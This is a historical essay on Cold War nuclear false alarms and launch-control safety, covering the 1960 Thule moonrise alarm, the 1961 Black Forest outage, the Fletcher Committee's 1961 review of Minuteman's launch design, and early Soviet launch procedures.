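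The fullest account of events at Thule comes from Stone and Banner (2000), two engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped design the system. In *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, they report that the warnings started at the lowest level and quickly rose to the highest. NORAD staff had to confirm the report by telephone with the radar site before NORAD could alert the president or SAC's bombers. An Air Force captain at the site thought the radar was malfunctioning and asked for time to check. He switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, saw that the echoes stopped, and concluded that they came from the Moon.

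The captain was right that the signals came from the Moon, but he could not have known this just from turning off the transmitter and seeing them stop. The test showed that they were reflections of the radar's own pulses, which ruled out a faulty receiver or an enemy transmitter, but a missile's echoes would have stopped too. Echoes from the Moon would have continued for two and a half seconds after he turned the transmitter off, and Stone and Banner don't mention a delay. They also date the alarm to 6 September, more than three weeks before the station opened, while the official histories give 5 October.

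It is less certain who else took part. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, described an informal threat-assessment conference in his talk *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which used the moonrise to argue that no proof can guarantee a program will do what people intend. He said the conference's members doubted the warning because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In Today I Found Out's popular retelling, *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII and Other Silly Cold War*, Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked the intelligence chief, Harris Hull, where Khrushchev was, and called off the alert when he heard the answer.

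Khrushchev really was in New York, at the United Nations. The claim that tension was low is more debatable, since in May the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris had collapsed. Officers could well have discussed where Khrushchev was, because Soviet leaders were unlikely to start a nuclear war while he was in the target country. But neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues mention him. Ray explains that NORAD dismissed the warning because the system had raised its highest alarm without predicting that anything would land. Ray's account is better evidence, though both reasons could have played a part.

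NORAD could not compare Thule's report with one from another BMEWS station. The Alaskan one opened in 1961 and the British one in 1963.

### Why the Moon's echo looked like a missile's

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. The pulse travels to the target and back at the speed of light, $c$, so for a target at distance $d$ the delay is

$$t = \frac{2d}{c}.$$

A radar echo takes 2.56 seconds to return from the Moon, about 384,400 kilometres away, and 0.02 seconds from a missile 3,000 kilometres away. One might therefore expect the radar to tell them apart easily.

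The trouble is that a radar sends many pulses, and they all look alike. ArmsNet, a website of weapons data, lists a rate of 27 pulses a second for Thule's search radar, or one every 0.037 seconds. In that time a pulse can go out and back over a distance of

$$\frac{299{,}792}{2 \times 27} \approx 5{,}551.7 \text{ km}.$$

This is a little beyond the 5,000 kilometres that the radar was supposed to cover. An echo from any missile within range therefore returns before the next pulse leaves, and a simple ranging circuit can safely time each echo from the most recent pulse. That stops working for anything further away. In the 2.56 seconds before a pulse returns from the Moon, the radar sends out 69 more. If the circuit times the echo from the last of those, the apparent distance is

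$$384{,}400 - 69 \times 5{,}551.7 \approx 1{,}330 \text{ km},$$

well within missile range. The particular figure is not important, because the Moon's distance varies by tens of thousands of kilometres over a month, and ArmsNet's pulse rate may describe a later version of the radar. At any similar rate, the Moon would usually seem to be at some distance where a missile could be. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of Brainerd Holmes, who had managed the project for the contractor RCA, explained the alarm in much the same way.

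A missile radar could pick up the Moon because the Moon's size more than makes up for its distance. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance. Stone and Banner write that the prototype for the tracking radars, at Millstone Hill in Massachusetts, had to detect a target of one square metre at over 4,800 kilometres. The Moon is about 80 times as far away, which weakens an echo by a factor of about 41 million. But the Moon's disc has an area of about 9.5 trillion square metres. Even though it reflects only about 7% as well as a perfect target of that size, its echo could be some 16,000 times stronger than the faintest one the radar had to detect.

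An engineer could have done this calculation years before. The US Army had bounced radar pulses off the Moon in 1946, and Lincoln Laboratory used its Millstone Hill radar for lunar experiments as well as missile work. The designers of BMEWS knew the necessary physics, but apparently none of them had asked how a program written only for missiles would handle radar echoes from the Moon.

The rising Moon approached Thule far more slowly than a missile would. The Earth's rotation carries Thule towards the rising Moon at about 110 metres a second, while a long-range missile travels at several kilometres a second. An object approaching as slowly as the Moon could not reach the United States on a ballistic path, which may be why no impact predictions appeared.

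*BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a technician who worked at Thule, supports this idea. McManus recalled that the echoes' angles and speeds did not fit the computer's model of a real threat, but that the number of echoes overwhelmed the system and sent thousands of warnings to NORAD. If so, enough echoes could raise the alarm level even when they did not look like missiles. However, his account is probably second-hand. He belonged to the crew of the tracking radar, which came later, and he describes NORAD shutting the doors of its headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, although in 1960 NORAD was still working in a three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base.

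### Fixing the moonrise fault

RCA first proposed what Stone and Banner call a "low-perigee test". Perigee is the point of an orbit nearest the Earth, so the test presumably checked whether an object's path came close to the ground, as a missile's does. The test removed most, but not all, of the Moon alarms.

In December 1960 a team from Lincoln Laboratory visited Thule, and one of its members had the simpler idea of changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. A missile's echo returns within 0.04 seconds, almost always before the frequency changes. The Moon's echo takes 2.56 seconds, and by then the radar has switched at least once, so the receiver no longer picks it up. The radar would need to rotate among at least three frequencies, because with only two it would sometimes have switched back in time to receive the Moon's echo. At 27 pulses a second, the changes would affect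 missile echoes from only about one pulse in 54.

The team presented the idea to NORAD's commander on 20 January 1961, so the repair took more than three months from the alarm, not the few weeks that some accounts give. Accounts also differ on who deserves the credit. *Time* wrote that Holmes, who was telephoned at home during the alarm, worked out the cause and enabled the system to distinguish the Moon from missiles. McManus credited RCA's engineers with a device called the "Moon Gater", which shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half. Since RCA ran the station, its engineers may have built what Lincoln Laboratory recommended.

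According to McManus, staff turned the Moon Gater on whenever they expected a moonrise in one of the radar's sectors. It left the receivers slightly out of tune, and the status lights in the control room routinely turned yellow, which normally meant that a component was marginal.

The Moon was the first of several sources of false alarms. According to Ray, electrical interference from vehicles near the antennas and from test equipment used on the receivers also registered as threats. Engineers fitted the vehicles with suppressors and moved the test equipment into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans at Thule and in Alaska, until a modification in July 1961 excluded them. Ray reports that each remedy worked, but each came only after the problem had caused an alarm. NORAD could fix problems this way because none of these alarms led to anything worse.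 It also helped that the early false alarms were easy to recognize. The interference, for instance, appeared in only one fan, and a missile should cross both.

### What later retellings added

The moonrise story has been popular for decades, and its basic facts are sound. Smith's notes trace it to newspaper reports from December 1960, within three months of the event. Some of its best-known details are less well supported.

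Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues give a percentage. Someone may have converted "alarm level five" into a probability. The study by Wainstein and colleagues is numbered S-467 on its cover but S-468 in the catalogue entry in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).

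Even if an instrument at NORAD did display 99.9%, the figure would have meant very little. Nobody can measure an error rate of one in a thousand from five days of operation. Engineers could have calculated such a rate in advance, but only from the causes of error they had thought of, which did not include the Moon.

Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Smith wrote of "a large contingent", and *A rising moon*, a short text from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, gives "dozens". The official histories give no number. The beams swept the sky every few seconds, so the Moon could have produced a new report on every sweep, and people could easily have confused the number of reports with the number of missiles.

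Smith also repeated a story that an attempt to override the alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. This is conceivable, since in October 1960 Thule's main link to Colorado Springs ran through a submarine cable to Newfoundland, and the second main route, by radio, was not fully in service until September 1961. Ray confirms that cables broke in this period, but he blames fishing trawlers and doesn't connect any break with the moonrise. A break during the alarm would also be hard to reconcile with Stone and Banner's account, in which a captain discussed the warning with NORAD by telephone. A real cable failure from about the same time may have been added to the story of the alarm.

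How far American forces reacted is the most important disputed point and remains partly unresolved. Time described a "frantic flap", with bombers waiting on runways. Disaster-Wise's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014), a blogger's list of nuclear alerts, reports that some bases scrambled their B-47 bomber crews. The most dramatic version is a passage from a book by Marc Ian Barasch, reproduced in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish chronology. Barasch wrote that crews fuelled missiles, and he quoted an officer who recalled that "Fingers were definitely placed on buttons." But he called the radar "White Alice", the name of a communications network in Alaska, so he is a poor authority for details that nobody else confirms.

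Wainstein and colleagues' statement that SAC treated the alarm as false makes a general alert unlikely, though a few bases could still have sent crews to their aircraft while headquarters was deciding. Wright acknowledged that some accounts describe calm and others panic, and the National Security Archive concluded that people quickly understood the warning to be false. On the available evidence, the United States was not close to launching anything that day.

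### The silence of November 1961

A warning system can also cause alarm when it stops transmitting. Wainstein and colleagues noted that an enemy could jam, deceive or attack the BMEWS radars, but commanders could treat any such interference as a sign of a coming attack. This rule is sensible if only an enemy is likely to interrupt the system's transmissions.

On 24 November 1961, communications between NORAD and SAC failed, and missile-warning data from Thule stopped arriving. Disaster-Wise attributes both failures to a telephone technician, whose mistake shut down a microwave link near Colorado Springs. The episode is known as the Black Forest incident, after the link's location. In the usual telling, SAC ordered its alert crews to their bombers and relaxed only after the crew of an aircraft flying near Thule reported that the base was intact. There is much less public evidence for this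 account than for the moonrise alarm.

Officers had some reason to suspect an attack. Many analysts expected a first strike to begin with sabotage, and in May 1961, according to Disaster-Wise, a radical group had dynamited three microwave towers in the western United States and interrupted part of SAC's alert network. More importantly, the officers believed that the lines were separate, and independent lines rarely fail together. With invented numbers, if each line is out of service for one hour in 1,000, both will be out together only about once in 114 years, so an officer who finds both out will reasonably suspect an enemy. But if both lines pass through one relay station that is out of service for one hour in 10,000, the relay alone will cut off both about once every 14 months.

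The designers had deliberately separated Thule's lines. By the autumn of 1961, one route ran by submarine cable to Newfoundland and then overland through New York, Georgia and Texas, while the other went by radio to Baffin Island and Labrador. But both ended in Colorado Springs. SAC got the radar's missile data through NORAD, because Air Force headquarters had rejected a plan to send it to SAC directly from the site. A fault between Colorado and Omaha could therefore cut SAC off from both Thule's data and NORAD's advice, even if both routes from Greenland were working.

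Planners had wrongly assumed that lines shown as separate on a diagram were also separate on the ground. An engineer could have found the shared link beforehand by tracing every circuit from end to end, including the parts that belonged to the telephone company. This problem was easier to solve than the one behind the moonrise alarm, because the number of relay stations was finite and they were already listed.

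### The radar alarm of October 1962

When American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, the expensive BMEWS radars faced north over the Arctic, and the United States had very little radar coverage of the Caribbean. Wainstein and colleagues note that missiles from Cuba would have avoided BMEWS altogether.

The Air Force improvised with a BMEWS-type tracking radar at Moorestown, New Jersey. Air Defense Command had recommended keeping the radar for tests and then for tracking satellites. On 24 October, in the middle of the crisis, the Air Force switched it from tracking satellites to watching for missiles from Cuba.

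On the morning of 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was heading for the area of Tampa, Florida. NORAD passed the warning on, but the predicted moment of impact went by without an explosion. The operators had reportedly been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. The detailed account comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who published it in 1993. The National Security Archive confirms more generally that false warnings occurred during the crisis, some of them involving NORAD, and that almost nobody knew of them for many years.

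The operators would probably have recognised the simulated missile if an ordinary satellite had not appeared at the same time, and the satellite would hardly have looked like an attack on Tampa without the ordinary test tape. The assumption that people could always tell a test from live operation had failed. In 1979, simulated attack data again appeared on NORAD's live displays.

Engineers had modified the Thule and Alaskan stations in 1961 to keep satellites from setting off alarms, and NORAD had a centre that calculated orbits and issued bulletins on where known objects would appear on radar. But Moorestown reportedly received no notice of this satellite, because the people who usually provided it had other duties during the crisis. The crisis that gave the radar its new job therefore also removed one of the protections against a false alarm, which a peacetime test would have been unlikely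 to reveal.

The timing was much worse than in 1960. Nobody at NORAD could have argued that international tension was low, and a single missile from Cuba was a more believable threat than a massive attack during a calm period. The strongest evidence that the alarm was false was that Tampa had not been hit, which NORAD could learn only by waiting until after the predicted impact. A policy of launch on warning would not have allowed that wait.

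## Flaws in the Minuteman launch system, 1958–1963

The Air Force began developing Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM, in 1958. A fault in its launch system might have fired the missiles, so the only safe way to find faults was on paper. NORAD, by contrast, found the faults in its early-warning radars by running them and waiting for false alarms.

Minuteman's electronics transmitted and carried out launch orders that people had given. They did not warn of attacks or decide how to respond, but they handled more of the launch process than the equipment of most other strategic weapons did, and in late 1960 civilians at the Pentagon began to raise concerns. John Rubel, a senior official in weapons research, sent the Air Force a memorandum about Minuteman in November. McNamara wrote to the Air Force about the missile's flexibility in April 1961 and also raised its safety in July.

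The Air Force set up a committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive who later ran NASA. Its members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, RAND, universities, the CIA and the military. Their three-volume report of 27 September 1961 survives, with some passages censored, in *Fletcher Committee*, a file from the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division, which managed Minuteman.

### Fifty missiles on one network

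A Minuteman squadron had fifty missiles, each in its own unmanned silo, or launch facility. It also had five launch control facilities, the underground posts where pairs of officers waited for orders. Each post was responsible for ten silos, but its launch command went to all fifty. The Air Force planned to have 600 missiles, or twelve squadrons.

SAC headquarters could send the order to fire by several radio and telephone channels. According to the National Park Service's *ewo countdown*, which describes a later version of the system, the officers at the control post checked that the order was genuine and then unlocked a small red safe holding two launch keys. In the 1961 design, the post's equipment then sent a 56-bit message down buried cables. These linked each silo to its control post, its neighbours and three other relay points, and each silo passed on any valid launch message it received.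 The message could therefore reach surviving silos even if an attack had cut much of the network.

The message identified the post that had sent it, included an 18-bit "fire code", and specified one of two war plans: a salvo, in which all the missiles fired at once, or a "ripple", in which each fired after its own delay, which technicians could set in advance to as much as half an hour. The message did not select a particular missile or target.

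Each missile had only one target. Its computer stored the guidance data for that target on a magnetic disc, in about sixty 27-bit words. Technicians also had to turn the whole missile in its silo to face the right way, as *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024) explains. Changing the target therefore required a visit to the silo.

A president who wanted to fire quickly could not fire fewer than fifty missiles from a squadron. The committee thought the best argument for smaller launches was that escalation to a full nuclear exchange was the greatest danger in any conflict, and that a country that could fire only fifty missiles at a time had few ways to hold back.

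The Air Force also required each missile to launch within two minutes of the alert signal. Burr explains that American planners wanted to destroy Soviet nuclear forces before they could be used and regarded many of these targets as "time urgent". The committee at first saw no reason for the two-minute rule, which seemed to increase the danger from "an impetuous launch control officer". It eventually accepted that speed could help the missiles survive an attack, but described the purpose as responding quickly to a decision, which need not mean launching on warning.

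### Two votes, six hours and the INHIBIT command

The basic safeguard was that the missiles would fire immediately only if two control posts sent a launch command. Each silo recorded which post had sent the first command and ignored any repeat from that post, so one crew could not supply both commands. This protected against a crew that misread an order or went mad.

But requiring a second vote also made the squadron easier to disarm. If an attack destroyed four of the five posts, the survivors in the fifth could never supply that vote. The designers therefore let a single post launch the whole squadron after a six-hour delay.

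A silo could not distinguish a launch command sent by the only surviving crew from one sent by a lone rogue crew, because in both cases it received one command and no second one. The six-hour delay gave any other surviving crews time to suspend the launch with an INHIBIT command. Stopping a rogue launch therefore required at least one other post that could send the INHIBIT. In 1962, Bell Laboratories engineers studying the system examined power failures that could prevent a post from doing so.

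The INHIBIT command could also be misused. If it fully cancelled a launch, a single disloyal officer could block every launch order by sending INHIBIT repeatedly. So the designers arranged for a second launch command, from a different post, to start the countdown despite any INHIBIT.

Each of these rules makes sense on its own, but together they could produce a dangerous sequence:

1. A crew at post A sends a launch command by mistake.
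2. Another crew notices and sends INHIBIT, and all fifty missiles hold.
3. The silos still have A's vote on record.
4. One launch command from post B, C, D or E now fires the squadron, with no six-hour wait.

The missiles returned to normal only after someone had taken action at every silo. Until then, the INHIBIT, the squadron's main protection against a mistaken launch, left the squadron one command away from firing. The crews at some posts might not have known this.

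The committee pointed out that this would happen at the worst possible time, because a false launch order followed by a cancellation is a real emergency and the crews would be waiting for the next message. The committee predicted that they would be "quite trigger happy." A second crew might respond to anything that sounded urgent, and the committee wrote that "a psychotic can now act effectively."

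An immediate launch of the squadron without authority normally required four people, two officers at each of two posts. Two officers were enough after an INHIBIT, or after six hours with no interference. The committee found that a technician working alone during maintenance could reach the decoders in a silo, learn the codes, generate two launch commands and fire all fifty missiles.

The committee wanted the silos to clear an old vote automatically after a short delay, with extra logic to stop one officer from blocking launches permanently. John Bower of RAND and engineers at Boeing had already suggested something similar. In their design, a launch command would lapse after about five minutes, so nobody would need INHIBIT.

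Bower also had a cleverer solution for a lone surviving crew. A crew that believed it was alone would send a coded roll call to the other four posts. If none replied, the silos would accept that crew's commands without a second vote or the six-hour wait. However, a post that had been cut off could be as silent as one that had been destroyed. A saboteur who isolated one post might therefore have been able to make its crew appear to be the only survivors, and the six-hour delay would no longer have been there as a safeguard.

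### A code that noise could guess in fifteen hours

The last check on a launch command was mechanical. A small wheel in each silo moved forward one step for every correct bit of the 18-bit fire code and returned to the start at any wrong bit. If it completed all eighteen steps, the countdown began. The electronic circuits before it worked differently, so a fault that made them accept a false command would not necessarily make the wheel accept it too.

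The committee's engineers asked what would happen if a broken circuit fed random electrical pulses to this wheel. They estimated that an average attempt would last about a tenth of a second, since most attempts fail within the first few bits. There are

$$2^{18} = 262{,}144$$

possible codes, and that many attempts take about 26,200 seconds, or 7.3 hours. Random pulses repeat some wrong codes, so they are not certain to succeed in that time. In 15 hours, the engineers' own figure, they would get about 540,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of them is right is

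$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{262{,}144}\right)^{540{,}000} \approx 0.87.$$

This calculation treats the decoder in isolation. A launch message from outside had to pass the electronic checks before its fire code reached the wheel, and driving the wheel took a fairly large current. The engineers acknowledged the need for a large current but thought a failing power supply might well provide one. They recommended that Western Electric, which was already analysing the system's failures, test the idea.

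For comparison, Bell Laboratories calculated that random noise would produce a complete 56-bit message about once in 200,000 years in a group of ten silos. The figure appears in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which reprints parts of the Bell study for use on a later version of Minuteman.

Both figures can be correct. They differ so much because one assumes that the noise enters before all the checks, and the other assumes that it enters after most of them. An engineer who thought only about noise on the cables would have concluded that the code was extremely safe. The Fletcher engineers agreed that the full message was long enough, but they had also considered a fault inside the silo.

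A person trying to discover the code would have been more dangerous than noise. Because the wheel went back at the first wrong bit, anyone who could tell when it did so could work out the code one bit at a time. Each bit is either a one or a zero, so a wrong guess reveals the right answer. At most 18 failed attempts would reveal the whole code, whereas someone guessing blindly might have to try 262,144 codes. The committee compared this to opening a safe by listening to the tumblers, and wanted engineers to try to deduce the code from the equipment's electrical emissions.

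The committee suggested making the decoder wait at least a minute after any wrong code, so that trying all 262,144 codes would take about six months. But the engineers noted that a hardware failure could go undetected for a month, and in thirty days random pulses would still produce 43,200 attempts, with about a 15% chance of success. This risk supports the committee's recommendation that the control posts monitor the wheel's position at all times, since a wheel that keeps moving when nobody has sent a command is a clear sign of trouble.

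### Why the calculated probabilities meant little

The Air Force had set an extremely low limit on the chance of an accidental launch over ten years, and an even lower one for one piece of equipment. The committee argued that these figures had "very little meaning" and didn't try to recalculate them. It reasoned that the chance that the analysts had missed the worst failure mode was probably much higher than either figure.

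A hypothetical example shows why this argument is so strong. Suppose engineers calculate the risk of a launch from every failure mode they know about and get one in a billion. Suppose there is also a one in 100 chance that they missed a serious failure mode, which would have a one in 1,000 chance of launching a missile. That possibility adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure, so making the known parts ten times more reliable would hardly change the total.

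The committee had good reasons to think that engineers had missed something. About a thousand wires ran from each control post into the squadron's network. Launch commands, safety commands, status reports and maintenance signals shared the same cables. The report compared the system to "one big digital computer" operating fifty missiles, and said its failure modes were almost impossible to analyse. Nobody knew how a nearby nuclear explosion would affect the cables, or what corrosion and short circuits might do to the coded signals.

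Testing was of limited help. According to the engineering volume, the only fully effective test of safety from unwanted launch would be the finished force itself, with 600 missiles ready to fire. The volume also warned that major weapons accidents tended to happen during tests and exercises, when people had removed some of the safeguards. Minuteman's routine tests, for example, sent signals through the vital launch circuits and partly bypassed the decoder's protection. The committee therefore wanted tests designed to find unexpected problems, and proposed permanent "devil's advocate" teams to attack the system.

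The same problem affected the human safeguards. SAC did not allow anyone to handle a nuclear weapon alone, on the assumption that two people were unlikely to go wrong together. The committee doubted that people in similar surroundings behave independently, and noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in bursts. It also worried about boredom, since a launch officer's career could hardly benefit from an assignment in which "the well done job is doing nothing". The committee thought two people were too few for a system that could fire fifty missiles at once.

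The Pentagon's safety directive for nuclear weapons, issued in June 1960, dealt mainly with how people handled the weapons. The committee found that Minuteman more than met the directive, but that the directive did not suit such a highly automated weapon. Its rules on conduct and simple mechanical failures barely covered faulty signals in a complicated network. Its timetable was also unsuitable, because redesigning a machine already in production may take years, much longer than changing a procedure. The directive required only one safety study to take place more than ninety days before a weapon entered service, while the committee thought that fixing a problem in Minuteman's equipment would take about three years.

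The committee believed that all its safety ideas could have been proposed two or three years earlier, when the Air Force was inspecting the design. SAC had contributed its views then, but the president's science advisers and the civilian Pentagon apparently had not. SAC would have to use the missile in war, which probably explains why the design paid close attention to surviving an attack. The flaws in the INHIBIT rule seem to have come less from incompetence than from the fact that too few people whose job was to worry about accidents had helped write the specification.

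### One missile or fifty

Rubel warned in his memoir, *Doomsday Delayed* (2008), that the early design could have launched fifty missiles by accident. In 1961, the committee had rated the system's protection against accidental launches on a scale of satisfactory, marginal and unsatisfactory. It rated protection against launching one missile as unsatisfactory and protection against launching a whole squadron of fifty as marginal. The committee considered a fifty-missile accident less likely than a single launch, but still too likely.

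This order fits how the system worked. Random pulses that turned the wheel in one silo would start the countdown in that silo only. To launch all fifty missiles, a fault had to produce valid commands that the network would relay. That was harder, but a network that could spread a real message through a damaged squadron would spread a false one too.

The report therefore supports Rubel's fear, though it does not suggest that launching fifty missiles was the most likely accident. It may still have been the worse risk. A single missile would have killed a great many people, but Soviet leaders might have believed an American explanation. It is hard to imagine them believing one after fifty launches. The committee's ratings were also judgments, and it had just explained why nobody could calculate the real probabilities.

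The committee also rated four proposed redesigns. The one from Boeing and Bower was the most flexible, with six possible targets for each missile and the option to fire missiles singly or in groups, but it got the same two safety ratings as the original. A proposal from Space Technology Laboratories, the Air Force's technical adviser, was no better on safety. Only two closely related designs, which added a separate switch to enable each missile, were rated satisfactory against both kinds of accident.

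### The Air Force's case and the fail-enabled switch

The committee's first idea for an enabling switch was to station one or more officers in a hardened room next to each silo. They would keep the power to the rocket igniter and the silo door disconnected until they received a proper order, so that an electronic fault elsewhere could not launch the missile. Their presence would also deter intruders, who could otherwise enter a silo before guards could reach it.

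The Air Force office had three objections. Staffing 600 silos around the clock would double the cost of operating the missiles over five years. Protecting a person from a nearby nuclear explosion would be difficult. Other precautions might become lax if everyone relied on the officer at the silo. The committee accepted that the first two were major problems but thought training could deal with the third.

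The schedule was a more general obstacle. The Air Force had orders to have the first missile ready in July 1962, less than a year after the report, and each new wing (three squadrons) was to follow three months after the last. A major design change could take two years to test and approve. Officials feared that "quick and dirty" changes would introduce new faults, a reasonable fear given what SAGE's programmers had learned about small modifications. They also wanted no change that might increase the calculated chance of a false launch, but the committee noted that calculating the effect of a change was "next to impossible", so both sides had to rely on engineering judgment.

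The compromise was a switch that an officer could operate from the control post. Each post would send a continuous tone to each of its ten silos, over a cable system used for status reports. While the tone arrived, a motor-driven switch in the silo would keep the ignition and silo-door circuits open, so that current could not flow. The officer would enable a missile by stopping the tone, but the missile would still need a valid launch command to fire.

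If an explosion or a fault cut the cable, the tone would also stop, and the missile would be enabled. Such a device is fail-enabled because it permits launch when it loses its control signal, whereas a fail-safe device would block launch. The designers chose fail-enabled switches because one explosion near a control post could cut the cables to all ten of its silos, and fail-safe switches would then have disabled all ten missiles.

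This choice made sense for a force meant to survive an attack, but a broken wire or a faulty tone generator would remove the safeguard from a missile even in peacetime. Two months after the report, the Black Forest incident showed how easily an ordinary fault could interrupt military communications. Such faults continued after the Cold War. Cronk (2010) reported in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* that a control centre in Wyoming lost communication with fifty Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes in October 2010.

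The switch also offered no protection against a single fault that could defeat both it and the decoder. For instance, a power failure in the silo might stop the tone receiver and send pulses to the decoder wheel, enabling the missile when the switch was needed to prevent a launch.

Even so, the committee thought the switch was a great improvement and recommended installing it immediately, while admitting several weaknesses. A long cable separated the switch from the officer who controlled it. The switch was also in the same room as the launch controls, so a separate group of people did not have to agree. One suggestion was to lock the enabling switches behind dials set to a four-letter code word, which a higher commander could withhold until needed.

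The switch also let the officers fire only certain missiles, since an ordinary launch command would fire only those they had enabled. They could also interrupt a ripple launch if they learned that the first missiles had launched by mistake. However, this required all five posts to cooperate. If one post was destroyed, its ten missiles would be enabled and would respond to any valid launch order, whether or not anyone wanted to fire them.

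### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force adopted the enabling switch, and by September 1962, when Bell Laboratories completed its safety study, the first set of official changes to the launch equipment included a fail-enabled system. The silos' electronics now also included a "volatile decoder", which suggests that the Air Force had accepted the committee's advice to make the codes disappear if anyone opened the equipment. Control posts had a light that showed when a missile's switch had left the safe position. The 18-bit fire code and the INHIBIT command remained. It is less clear whether the Air Force adopted the automatic reset.

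The committee had warned that the period before a squadron's fifty missiles were all in place would be "extremely dangerous", because several of the safety rules would not yet be in effect. For instance, the two-post rule offers little protection when only one post is working. The Air Force put its first Minuteman missiles on alert in late October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, before the squadron was finished. No accidental launch followed.

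The committee's request for more realistic estimates of failure also led to a lasting method of analysis, the fault tree. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories with inventing it around 1961 to evaluate Minuteman's launch control system. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

The Bell engineers illustrated it with a domestic hot-water tank. The tank bursts if the heater stays on and the relief valve also fails. The heater can stay on because the thermometer fails ($B$), the controller fails ($C$) or the gas valve sticks open ($D$). If $A$ is the failure of the relief valve, the tank bursts when

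$$A \text{ and } (B \text{ or } C \text{ or } D).$$

The engineers' fault tree for Minuteman's enabling switch consisted mostly of "or" connections, in which any one fault is enough to cause a failure. "And" connections are safer because several faults have to occur together. In an explanation that Boeing reprinted, the engineers said that because the switch was designed to fail enabled, any of many different single faults could arm it.

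The trees also helped the engineers study inspection. Suppose that an accident requires two devices to fail, $A$ and $B$, and that nobody checks either one. If they fail at constant low rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the chance that both have failed by time $T$ is about $\lambda_A\lambda_B T^2$. If someone now checks just one of the devices at the end of each of $n$ equal periods, and repairs it when necessary, the chance falls to about

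$$\frac{\lambda_A\lambda_B T^2}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With ten periods, the risk drops by 45%. Even constant monitoring can only halve it, because the unchecked device may fail first and stay broken for years without anyone noticing. The first failure of the checked device then causes the accident before anyone can repair it. The engineers were surprised to find that it makes no difference whether one checks the more reliable device or the less reliable one. A warning light on Minuteman's enabling switch was therefore useful but could not compensate for hidden faults in the rest of the launch circuit.

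Bell's engineers warned that people tend to place "implicit faith" in numbers and forget how uncertain the assumptions were. They thought the calculations were most useful for identifying the critical parts of the system. A fault tree can reveal a combination of failures that nobody had noticed, but only if someone has thought of each individual failure. A fault tree would probably have exposed the INHIBIT problem, because all the necessary steps were already in the design.

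The method soon spread. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* reports that engineers now use it in nuclear power, aerospace, chemical plants and pharmaceuticals, and that an international standard describes it.

Fault trees are weaker at predicting how an organisation will treat a safeguard after installing it. Minuteman crews later had to enter an eight-digit code on a panel in the control centre to unlock the missiles. According to Blair (2015), the former launch officer, the code before 1977 was 00000000, and all the crews knew it. The Air Force, however, told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair is right, the lock worked as designed but would not have stopped anyone who reached the panel.

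## Soviet launch automation from Khrushchev to Perimeter, 1959–1985

On 23 June 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned Averell Harriman, a visiting American who had been ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War, "If you start a war, we may die but the rockets will fly automatically." The wording comes from notes by Harriman's companion Charles Thayer, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reproduces. Some later writers have treated the remark as an early hint of a doomsday machine.

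Khrushchev's use of the word "automatically" in 1959 is poor evidence of an automated launch system. The State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1959) shows that the argument broke out over lunch at a country house, after the toasts. Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights in Berlin, and he boasted at the same lunch that American missiles could carry a warhead of only ten kilograms, against 1,300 for Soviet ones. He spoke through an interpreter, so "automatically" may not be exactly what he said in Russian. He may have meant only that retaliation was certain.

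The Soviet missile force of 1959 could not have done what he described. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that a special directorate of the Defence Ministry kept the warheads in its own storage sites, while the early missiles stood on duty without them. Firing one probably went like this:

1. The high command sent an order, with an authorisation code, over ordinary military cable or radio.
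2. The missile unit compared the code with one that the General Staff, the body that runs the Soviet armed forces, had distributed in advance.
3. The directorate's staff took a warhead out of storage, moved it to a meeting point and attached it to the missile.
4. The crew prepared the missile and launched it.

The warheads had no electronic locks, but storing them away from the missiles provided much the same protection. A missile could not be launched automatically because someone first had to fetch its warhead.

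### Monolit, Signal and the thirteen-second order

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 put this arrangement under strain. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews that a contractor gathered for the Pentagon, includes an account by Varfolomei Korobushin, later deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet land-based missiles. Korobushin recalled being told of the decision to attach the existing warheads to the missiles, very few of which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. He also said that one early missile took 20 minutes to prepare. Soviet radars later gave about 14 minutes' warning, so even with those radars the missile could have been destroyed before launch.

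Orders also moved slowly. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman tells the story partly through Valery Yarynich, a communications officer who spent the crisis with a missile division in the Urals. A telegraph there printed the code word "Brontozavr" (brontosaurus), the signal to switch the division's communications from peacetime to combat use. People had to read the tape, recognise the word and pass it on.

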